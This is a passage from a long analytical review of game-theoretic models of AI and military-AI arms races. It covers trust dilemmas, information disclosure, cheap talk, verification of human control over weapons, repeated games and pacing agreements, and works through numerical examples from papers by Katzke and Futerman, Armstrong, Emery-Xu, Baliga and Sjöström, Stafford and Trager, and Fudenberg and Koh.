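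The rules also lead to opposite predictions about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes governments more afraid of a larger one. In the example, raising the perceived *C* from 2 to 3 makes a moratorium stable under the winner's rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led to penalties or a shared prize, and might speed up a state that thought it was the safer one.

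### Is the race a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to race, without claiming that these are true. They argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions should want both sides to hold back.

The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports Fearon's argument that countermeasures might protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. Espionage might also wipe out any lead. If so, the main reason to race disappears, but a state might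 still race for a smaller advantage, with less danger of provoking a war.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about survival. A government that valued dominance for its own sake might prefer a risky victory to mutual restraint. Other governments may not understand the stakes, since policymakers without concrete evidence could dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

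These assumptions imply a danger of war. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival could finish. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the leading state would lose its lead if spies could steal the research, and its rival would have more reason to attack if they could not. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and says an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

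Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also makes a loss of control more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy its owner, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop controls. Sceptics doubt that AI can improve itself so quickly, and they note that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. This is a serious objection to the premise of a sudden leap, but it also weakens the case for racing, because a decisive advantage is unlikely without such a leap.

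The last danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of the state, so the United States might lose its democracy by winning the race. But the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves and count it as a benefit. An authoritarian government has no democracy to lose, so this danger might restrain only one of the two rivals.

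The race is a trust dilemma only if these dangers outweigh what a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the dangers need only be more than negligible for each state to hold back as long as it believes that the other will, but that condition is too weak. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a *c* of 1 is not negligible, but both countries still accelerate because being first is worth more.

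It is also unclear how much trust the states would need, because two entries in the payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, so holding back would always be best and trust would not matter. With these entries swapped, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state would then need to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too.

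An example in the same paper requires far more trust. In it, the United States is close to developing superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not develop it. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough because the dangers of racing are so great. That may be true with the payoffs in their table, but not with the risks in their example.

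The example treats defeat as being as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would have accepted slavery under the Nazis rather than risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. If the United States considered Chinese dominance half as bad as extinction and expected China to keep control of its system, it would need to be only 80 per cent sure of Chinese restraint.

### Narrower military systems

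*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and Katzke and Futerman address superintelligence, while the other two models address AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that its results may also apply to autonomous weapons. They would apply only if the winner took nearly the whole prize and a failure harmed both states alike. A drone that attacks its own side's troops, for example, meets neither condition.

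In the example with a *D* of 50, a state deployed first once the system was worth 5. If a failure did only half as much damage to the rival, this threshold would rise to 11.25. If the damage fell entirely on the state that deployed the system, the threshold would be 17.5, the same as the private and social break-even values, and the suicide region would disappear. But if the damage fell entirely on the rival, a state would deploy even a worthless system to avoid suffering the damage itself.

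A narrow weapon is also likely to bring a smaller and less lasting advantage. In the moratorium model, reducing *W* to 0.3 lowers the threshold for *C* from 2.8 to about 0.14, so the risk of even a fairly minor disaster could keep both states from racing. But failures of narrow weapons may do less damage than that. The model also assumes that a failure destroys the winner's prize, whereas an army can usually ground a faulty drone and repair it. We therefore cannot infer from the result for superintelligence whether states would show restraint with drones.

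Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to military AI in general. They think a treaty covering all AI is infeasible because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems that could design biological weapons.

Even a fairly simple program, not just a superintelligent one, could endanger both sides by launching nuclear weapons after a false alarm. But if two such programs were equally likely to fail, either state could roughly halve the danger by keeping people in charge of its own weapons.

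## Does knowing more about the rival calm the race?

In the stag hunt described at the beginning, a state holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Better intelligence may create that confidence, but its effect depends on what the government learns. A government can be ignorant of its own capability, its rival's capability, its rival's intentions, or whether people still control its rival's weapons. In the models, doubt about a rival's intentions can start a race that neither state wants, but knowing the rival's capability can make a race more dangerous.

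### When capability is hidden

Armstrong and colleagues solve their race, in which the state with the highest capability minus safety level wins, under three conditions. With no information, a state does not know even its own capability. With private information, each state knows only its own. With public information, each knows both. A state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*, and a high *µ* means that skill matters more than the speed a state gains by cutting safety. For two states, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

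| *µ* | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when states don't know where they stand in it, because reducing safety then gains them little. When *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, both states choose full safety and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, but it would also cause a disaster in 1 per cent of the races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI developers were this ignorant, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was, though a military that can test its drones on a range knows more.

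With private information, a state's safety level is its capability divided by 1 plus its enmity, so weak states take large risks, but they win only if their rival is weak too. With public information, the winner's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, as derived earlier, so two strong states will also take large risks if they are close in capability. When *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, the winner's safety level is below 0.5 in 25 per cent of races with private information and 44 per cent of races with public information. Doubling *µ* cuts these shares to 6 and 23 per cent.

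Two pairs of states with an enmity of 1 show what disclosure does:

| Capabilities | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Close rivals: 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| Distant rivals: 1 and 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

In the first pair, the leading state knows that it is strong and chooses a safety level of 0.8. When it learns how close its rival is, it cuts the level to 0.1. In the second pair, the leading state is only moderately strong and worries that its rival may be stronger, so it starts at 0.5. When it learns that its rival is far behind, it raises the level to 0.9.

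With an enmity of 1, disclosure makes the race safer if the trailing state has less than half of the leading state's capability, which is true of half of all pairs. Disclosure still raises the average risk when *µ* is 2. This is because a safety level cannot go above 1, so a gap of 1.5 adds no more safety than a gap of 1. When enmity is lower, disclosure can reduce the average risk (last row of the first table), because a trailing state that does not much mind losing will give up once it knows it is behind.

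### A race that the weaker state can win by luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs and the three information conditions of this model but no longer assume that the better performer always wins. Performance, which is still capability minus safety level, now only affects a state's chance of winning:

Chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead in performance))

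Here *m* is decisiveness, which plays the same role as 1/*σ* in the moratorium model. When *m* is zero, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in races with either no information or private information, the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness wherever there is any risk. For races with public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when the race is extremely decisive than when performance hardly matters. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

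Public information can be safer or more dangerous than private information, depending on decisiveness (*m*). States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the main simulation, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning. Public and private information would be equally risky, at about 49 per cent, if the better performer were certain to win.

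Decisiveness matters a lot in a public race. When two states know they are equally capable, their payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, where *m* is decisiveness and *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 1, the safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when decisiveness falls from 10 to 5, and reaches 1 when decisiveness falls to 2. With private information, a state does not know whether its race is close, so a fall in decisiveness changes its choice less.

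The next table solves their equations for public information, an enmity of 1 and the same two gaps as before.

| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk with a capability gap of 0.1 | Risk with a capability gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 24% |
| 10 | 73% | 79% | 27% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 10% |

When *m* is 2, rivals that are far apart in the race are more dangerous than close ones. The trailing state cuts its safety level to 0.66 to improve its chances, and it wins a quarter of the time. When *m* is 10, its safety level is 0.11, but it still wins 12 per cent of the time. A trailing state that knows it is far behind is therefore still dangerous, unless the race is so decisive that it cannot win.

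In both models only the winner can cause a disaster, which suits a single breakthrough better than two armies that both operate autonomous weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level count for up to half of the total. Each state then takes less care, because it gets less of the benefit. With no information, an enmity of 0.9 and equal weights, both states' safety levels fall to 55 per cent of what they were. For a *µ* of 1.44 and a fully decisive race, this raises the risk from 20 to 56 per cent. They also find that a state takes less care against a less fearful rival than against one that fears disaster as much as it does.

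### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race is the best-fitting example. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States put its own satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to start a race.

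The missile case is weaker. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this false belief drove the American build-up, and that a credible disclosure might have prevented it. But most of the build-up came after the United States had corrected this error. By 1961 it knew that it had about 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The case also concerns the number of missiles, whereas the model describes the care that goes into building them.

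Their account of the atomic bomb is better evidence on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work. American spending on the bomb rose to 0.4 per cent of GDP by 1944, and the United States went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Uncertainty about German progress added to the pressure. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

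For military AI, this suggests publishing capabilities early, while luck still matters a lot, and being more careful later. But a government cannot easily tell when *m* has passed 6, and it might have selfish reasons to hide a weakness or exaggerate a strength. Agreement may be easier to reach before anyone knows who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' model of a windfall clause, firms that make a pledge before they know each other's capabilities rarely want to withdraw after learning them.

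### Arming out of doubt about intentions

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, what each state doesn't know is instead how willing the other is to arm. The two states decide at the same time whether to arm. Both almost certainly have stag-hunt preferences, but there is a small chance that either is a committed armer, which arms whatever it expects the other to do.

In the following example (the numbers are not from the paper), mutual restraint is worth 0 and a state that holds back alone loses 10. A state that arms pays a cost that only it knows, which may include accidents and political opposition as well as money. It gains 0.4 if its rival is unarmed. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Arming then spreads in steps:

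1. A state with a cost below 0.4 arms whatever its rival does. There is a 5 per cent chance that a state is of this kind.
2. Every other state now sees at least a 5 per cent chance of facing an armed rival. Holding back would cost it 0.5 on average. Arming gains it 0.38 on average, so it arms if its cost is below 0.88. This raises the chance that a state arms to 11 per cent.
3. With an 11 per cent chance of facing an armed rival, a state arms if its cost is below about 1.46. The chance rises to 18 per cent.
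4. The same reasoning raises it to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to 100.

Both states therefore arm for certain. A state with a cost of 7 would much prefer mutual restraint, but it arms because it expects to lose 10 if it doesn't. The states reason through these steps before either has bought a weapon.

If each state could see the other's cost, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium about 90 per cent of the time, although the states would still have to trust each other to choose it. A committed armer would be present the other 10 per cent of the time. Knowing more about the rival therefore calms this race, unlike the race over capability.

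Whether arming spreads to everyone depends on how many states are close to the point of arming. In the example, each extra percentage point of expected arming adds another 1.2 points. If costs ranged up to 12 instead of 8, each point would add only 0.8, and the spread would stop at about 17 per cent. The share of states committed to arming matters much less. If it were 1 per cent instead of 5, all states would still arm, after a few more steps.

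The chain of fear also depends on the game being a stag hunt. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* compares it with the game of chicken, in which a state is more inclined to be aggressive when it expects its rival to give way. An arms race would be a game of chicken if it were more dangerous for both sides to have autonomous forces than to be the only side without them. A small chance of facing a rival committed to arming would then make a moderate state more cautious.

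### When talk can stop the spread

Baliga and Sjöström find that talking before deciding whether to arm can make a race very unlikely, provided that nations committed to arming are rare enough. This holds even though a nation loses nothing by promising not to arm, and one committed to arming would also claim to be peaceful, because it does best against an unarmed rival.

In the example, this can work if each state declares itself either peaceful or wary:

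| State's cost of arming | What it says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | "Peaceful" | Arms anyway |
| About 1.5 to 2.9 | "Wary" | Holds back only if its rival also says "wary" |
| Above about 2.9 | "Peaceful" | Holds back only if its rival also says "peaceful" |

Two states that say they are wary can trust each other, because a committed armer would rather pose as peaceful. A state that hears "peaceful" has a 23 per cent chance of being deceived, for an average loss of 2.3. If its cost of arming is above 2.9, it does better to take that chance than to arm. The wary states are the next that would arm out of fear, and by identifying themselves they stop the arming that would otherwise spread to everyone else.

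With 5 per cent committed armers, both states hold back 44 per cent of the time if they can talk, and never if they can't. If a smaller gain from arming alone reduced the share of committed armers to 1 per cent, both would hold back 65 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent of the time at a share of 0.1 per cent. But these results depend on the two governments understanding each other's words in this way, and it is equally consistent for both to ignore all talk and arm.

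China's statement about human-centred military AI at the summit in Spain is cheap talk in this sense, and we learn little from it unless governments also have a reason to admit that they are wary. Costly signals are harder to fake. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two groups that exchange such signals over generations, and finds that they can prevent needless wars but prolong a stalemate once violence has begun.

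### Human control can change after the inspector leaves

Learning a rival's intentions is hard with missiles and harder with human control, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. An inspector can at best establish how the weapon works on the day of the visit. If a state sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival will remove the approval step before a war, it is only 60 per cent confident of restraint, even after a visit that removes all doubt about the present. With the stag-hunt payoffs, it needs 67 per cent confidence to show restraint itself.

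Fear also spreads faster when a state loses less by loosening control. If the most it could lose by doing so were 4 in the example above, instead of 8, the chance that a state loosens control would rise from 10 to 34 to 92 and then to 100 per cent, in four steps instead of nine.

On the other hand, a state that can loosen control quickly has less need to do so in advance. If it could respond soon after discovering that its rival had loosened control, it might lose 3 instead of 10. The spread would then stop at about 29 per cent. This depends on the state noticing in time, and a change in software might become visible only when the weapons are already in use.

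It may therefore be best to inspect whatever is slow to change. A military that has dismissed its operators and closed their training schools cannot restore human control quickly, so the presence of operators is some evidence that it means to keep them. But it could keep them and still switch on full autonomy in a crisis. Equipment that physically prevents a weapon from firing without a signal from a person would be stronger evidence, if inspectors could be sure that the owner could not bypass it.

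### Proof of compliance and military secrets

An inspector who could read a weapon's software might be able to tell whether it needs approval to fire, but might also learn how it recognises targets and how to deceive it. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Their main results come from a model in which only one side can arm, and an appendix shows that the results still hold when both can.

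The stag hunt from the first section can illustrate the difficulty. Its payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual arming and 1 for restraint alone. Each form of inspection in the table gives a nation some confidence in its rival but exposes some of the nation's own secrets. The confidence levels and losses are invented.

| Form of inspection | Confidence that the rival complies | Loss from exposed secrets | Expected payoff from the agreement | Does the state accept? |
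|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and declarations | 50% | 0 | 2.0 | No, because it would do better by arming |
| Visits to command posts | 75% | 0.3 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Full access to software | 95% | 1.2 | 1.7 | No, because a race would be better |

An agreement is possible only if something like the middle row exists. Katzke and Futerman report that Vaynman and Volpe find this depends on two features of a technology: how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a country's armed forces and economy use it. Inspectors must see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and their inspections will reveal more secrets when the technology is widely used.

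Human control over weapons is hard to verify for two reasons. Inspectors would have to tell permitted weapons from forbidden ones, which is a finer distinction than that between military and civilian use. The software may also run on the same networks as the rest of a country's forces. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about monitoring superintelligence projects because they expect such a project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can already see. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

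They propose several ways to soften the trade-off. States could keep the computers that train the most advanced systems away from military ones, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones. Outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could add to what satellites show. And because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, states should be willing to expose some secrets to avoid it.

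Separate sites would do little to help inspect autonomous weapons, since the secrets are in the software that inspectors need to check. An auditor trusted by both states could read the software and report only whether the weapon requires human approval, but two rivals may not trust anyone that much. Whistleblowers look more promising, because the operators of a drone unit would notice if the drones no longer needed their approval. Many would be afraid to report it, though, especially in an authoritarian state.

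Several weak checks could together provide the imperfect verification that Katzke and Futerman consider good enough. If a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and a check would catch a cheat half the time, one clean result raises its confidence that the rival is not cheating to 67 per cent. Three clean results from independent checks raise it to 89 per cent. Three checks that all rely on the same copy of the software, supplied by the rival, would add little more confidence than one.

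## Do the results survive repetition, delay and more players?

Detecting a violation helps only if the injured state can still respond, and a one-shot game has no later round for a response. When two states face the same choice year after year, the prospect of a response can keep both restrained, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The threat of renewed arming

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 every year. Each holds back as long as both have always held back, and arms for ever after any violation. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let *δ* be the weight that a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Its two options are then worth:

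Keeping to restraint: 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

Arming now: 4 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*) + 2*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. A state that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. The later losses match or outweigh the gain if the state gives next year at least half as much weight as this year.

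The weight *δ* can reflect a government's chance of staying in power as well as its patience. If a government values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, but cares only about its own time in power and sees a 50 per cent chance of losing office before then, its *δ* is 0.45 and it cheats.

The threat is credible in one sense, because arming is the best response to a rival that arms. But both states would be better off forgiving a violation and starting again, and a state that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat. With these payoffs, one year of renewed arming is never enough to deter cheating. Two years are enough if *δ* is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54.

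Slow detection weakens the threat too. A nation that cheats unnoticed for *L* years gets a payoff of 4 in each of them, so restraint requires *δ* to the power *L* to be at least 1/2. *δ* must therefore be at least 0.71 if discovery takes two years and 0.87 if it takes five. Software that lets a drone fire without approval could easily stay hidden that long in peacetime.

False alarms can also restart a race between honest states. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one state wrongly concludes the other has cheated, *δ* has to be at least 0.56, and the race still resumes after ten years on average.

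Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because arming every year remains an equilibrium however patient the states are. Restraint also requires that the rivalry have no known last year. If both states knew that it would end in year ten, both would arm in that year. Neither would then have anything to lose by arming in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

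### When the first victory is final

The threat of renewed arming deters a state from cheating only if its rival's arming could still hurt it. Suppose that a state arming alone has a probability *v* each year of a victory from which its rival cannot recover, that the winner then gets 4 every year for good, and that neither state can win in this way if both arm. Restraint now requires *δ*(1 − *v*) ≥ 1/2. If *v* is 25 per cent, *δ* must be at least 0.67. If *v* is 50 per cent or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheat is at least as likely as not to win before its rival can punish it.

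In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a race that does end in a final victory and find that restraint is still possible. In each period, each of two states decides whether to do research on AI. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be "transformative AI". The first state to reach it gains in every later period, the other loses, and neither has any further moves. Because neither state knows in advance which discovery will be transformative, there is no known last round from which restraint could unravel.

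Under the proposed agreement, the trailing state does no research. Whenever the leading state discovers something new, it gives the trailing state one piece of older knowledge, which keeps the capability gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to the race. The leading state is sure to finish first, the trailing state gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

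### Why the gap may have to be neither small nor large

Which state has reason to break this agreement depends on the gap between them. A trailing state that is close behind has a good chance of winning the race and may prefer to take that chance. When it is far behind, the leading state will probably win anyway and has little reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the agreement holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. The trailing state defects if the gap is one, and the leading state defects if it is three or more.

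This "Goldilocks effect" arises only when ordinary advances (those short of transformative AI) are moderately valuable. If they are very valuable, no gap prevents a race. If they are worth little, a large enough gap prevents one, either because the trailing state gives up or because the leading state will share to avoid the accidents its rival would cause.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In the example, defeat lowers the loser's payoff by 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this loss to 1, the trailing state becomes willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leading state has so little to fear from a race that it will not share at any gap.

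The leading state might instead pay its rival to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the rival can take the money and resume research. Regular payments can fail because the gap grows while the rival stays out, until the rival is too far behind to be a threat and the leading state stops paying. The rival foresees this and would start racing before the payments stopped. The leading state foresees that in turn, so it never begins to pay. Sharing technology avoids the problem by preserving the trailing state's ability to race. Payments can also work where sharing does not, especially when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

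Stafford and Trager find that sharing can survive poor monitoring on either side. When the trailing state can do research in secret, it may still prefer not to if the decisive discovery is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or would be severe. When the leading state can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share something on a fixed schedule. But bad luck in research may leave it with nothing to share, and the trailing state cannot tell whether this has happened or the leader is cheating.

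Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build a bomb, and nine have done so. The first Soviet and American proposals only banned the spread of weapons, and the guarantee of civilian technology came after other countries objected. That history supports the idea that the treaty was a bargain, although some research finds that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

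The nuclear powers also already had the bomb and could offer reactors instead. A state that leads in military AI would have to find something worth sharing that did not improve its rival's weapons, and much of the useful software has both civilian and military uses. Methods for testing autonomous systems might qualify, because they would also make the rival's weapons less likely to fail.

### Holding a slower pace

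The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about races with no permanent winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms are "pacing" when they advance exactly as fast as the threshold.

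A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose that *α* is 30 per cent, *β* is 20 per cent and *g* is one half (these numbers are not from the paper). If both firms slow to half speed, each gives up 15 points of growth from its own work but escapes 10 points of damage from its rival's, a net loss of 5. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full 15. When the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, these two losses separate three cases:

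| Annual risk above the threshold | Can both firms pace for good? | Is permanent racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | No | Yes |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% | Yes | No |

In general the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety research lowers both, because firms then have less growth to give up. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 6 per cent.

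The middle row resembles a stag hunt. In the paper's example, if the rival races throughout, a leading firm that slows down until the rival catches up earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep the race going. If firms start too far above the threshold, the leading firm races for ever even in the equilibrium that allows pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

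A grim trigger, which threatens a permanent race, adds less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. The firms can sustain pacing by responding only to each other's present capabilities, and the threat does not lower the 5 per cent boundary. Either firm can secure the payoff of a race by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it accept less. Agreements that depend on past behaviour can still help by letting the firms take turns to develop, which under some conditions is better for both than pacing together.

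Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it, and that it brings neither profit nor risk until then. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lasting lead before its rival can react. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 per cent, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Annual risk above the threshold | Longest delay |
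|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 14% | 18.5 years |

When the risk is above 15 per cent, pacing holds however long the delay, because even a firm with a secret lead would not want to take that risk. Pacing fails at every delay when the risk is below 5 per cent. The paper suggests that outside evaluators who follow a firm's internal research could shorten the delay. Assuming a fixed delay is optimistic for military AI.

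### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July), presents the timing game described earlier. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and the risk of disaster disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, every equilibrium lies between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, and the upper limit is where continuing alone is no longer worth the risk. With the values used in one of the paper's charts, competing firms stop between 1.9 and 3.5 units of development, while firms that did not compete for market share would stop at 1.0.

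The paper compares this outcome with a coordinated stop by the firms, but has no separate section on welfare. Suppose development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 8 per cent a year and cuts its rival's at 5 per cent a year, and the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and doubles every two years.

| | Annual risk at which they stop | Time to that point | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
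| Firms that agree on a common stopping date | 3% | 3.2 years | 6% |
| Firms that compete | 8% | 6 years | 18% |

When the firms decide together, they weigh the risk against their net gain of 3 per cent, whereas a competing firm weighs it only against its own gain of 8 per cent. The common stopping date is best for the firms, but anyone else who would suffer in the disaster might want them to stop sooner.

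When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first is exposed, because its rival keeps gaining on it and the danger continues until the rival finds out. In one of the paper's examples, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the upper limit. The overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay approaches zero.

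Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Getting news of a rival's stopping somewhat faster can then make restraint impossible, even though getting it much faster would make restraint possible again. In one example, there is an 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop. Such a small chance matters only because disaster is very likely, occurring at an average rate of once per period. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, there is an equilibrium in which two firms that are willing to stop both do so immediately. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop. Below 0.56 periods, restraint is possible again, because a willing rival would follow quickly enough to make stopping first worth the risk.

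### From firms to states

Both papers are about firms, and each suggests only in a footnote that it may also apply to states. Several conditions would have to hold for it to do so.

The first is that progress by both sides benefits both. This is plausible for firms that sell better products, and for the civilian side of AI, but two armies that improve equally may gain nothing against each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the military case corresponds to a *β* almost as large as *α*. If *β* rises from 20 to 29 per cent in the example above, the risk at which pacing becomes possible falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, while the risk needed to rule out permanent racing stays at 15 per cent. Purely military rivals would therefore have more to gain from restraint, but they would also need to trust each other over a wider range of risks.

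For the threat of resuming the race to deter a rival, a state must also be able to carry it out after falling behind. In these models, a trailing firm earns less but can always keep developing. A trailing state may lose that ability, for example if its rival wins a final victory.

As in the models of a race to AGI, the disaster has to harm both governments, and both have to agree on how likely it is. But the firms care only about their lost profits, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down than they do.

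Finally, the source of the risk matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing a technology, not from using it, but autonomous weapons already in service can go wrong at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits them better because its risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version of the stopping game with lasting risk, in which only increases in the risk restrain the firms. Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent and another year of development adds one percentage point to a permanent annual risk. If the existing risk is 10 per cent, the firms stop once a year's development raises profits by less than 6.7 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, that threshold falls to 4 per cent because the firms have less expected future profit to lose.

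An army can also restart a programme it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit then no longer applies. Threats to resume could prolong a race or hold both sides to an earlier stop.

### Many competitors

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces two calculating players with a population of 100 in its main examples. Players race each other, usually in pairs, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe development is faster by a factor *s*, but a player that always neglects safety loses everything with probability *p*.

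When a race is short and the final prize *B* dominates, two safe players share the prize but take longer to win it. Scaled to the time they take, each player's payoff is *B*/2 if both are safe and (1 − *p*)*sB*/2 if both are unsafe, so both are better off with mutual safety if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, for a payoff of (1 − *p*)*sB*, and the safe player gets nothing. Safety spreads through the population only if it does better on average against an even mix of the two types, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

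If *s* is 1.5, safe development is better for everyone when the risk is above 33 per cent, but it spreads through a population that learns by imitation only when the risk is above 78 per cent. In the two-player game, mutual safety is an equilibrium when the risk is above 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent, two states that trusted each other could therefore stay safe, but a population that learns by imitation moves towards unsafe development.

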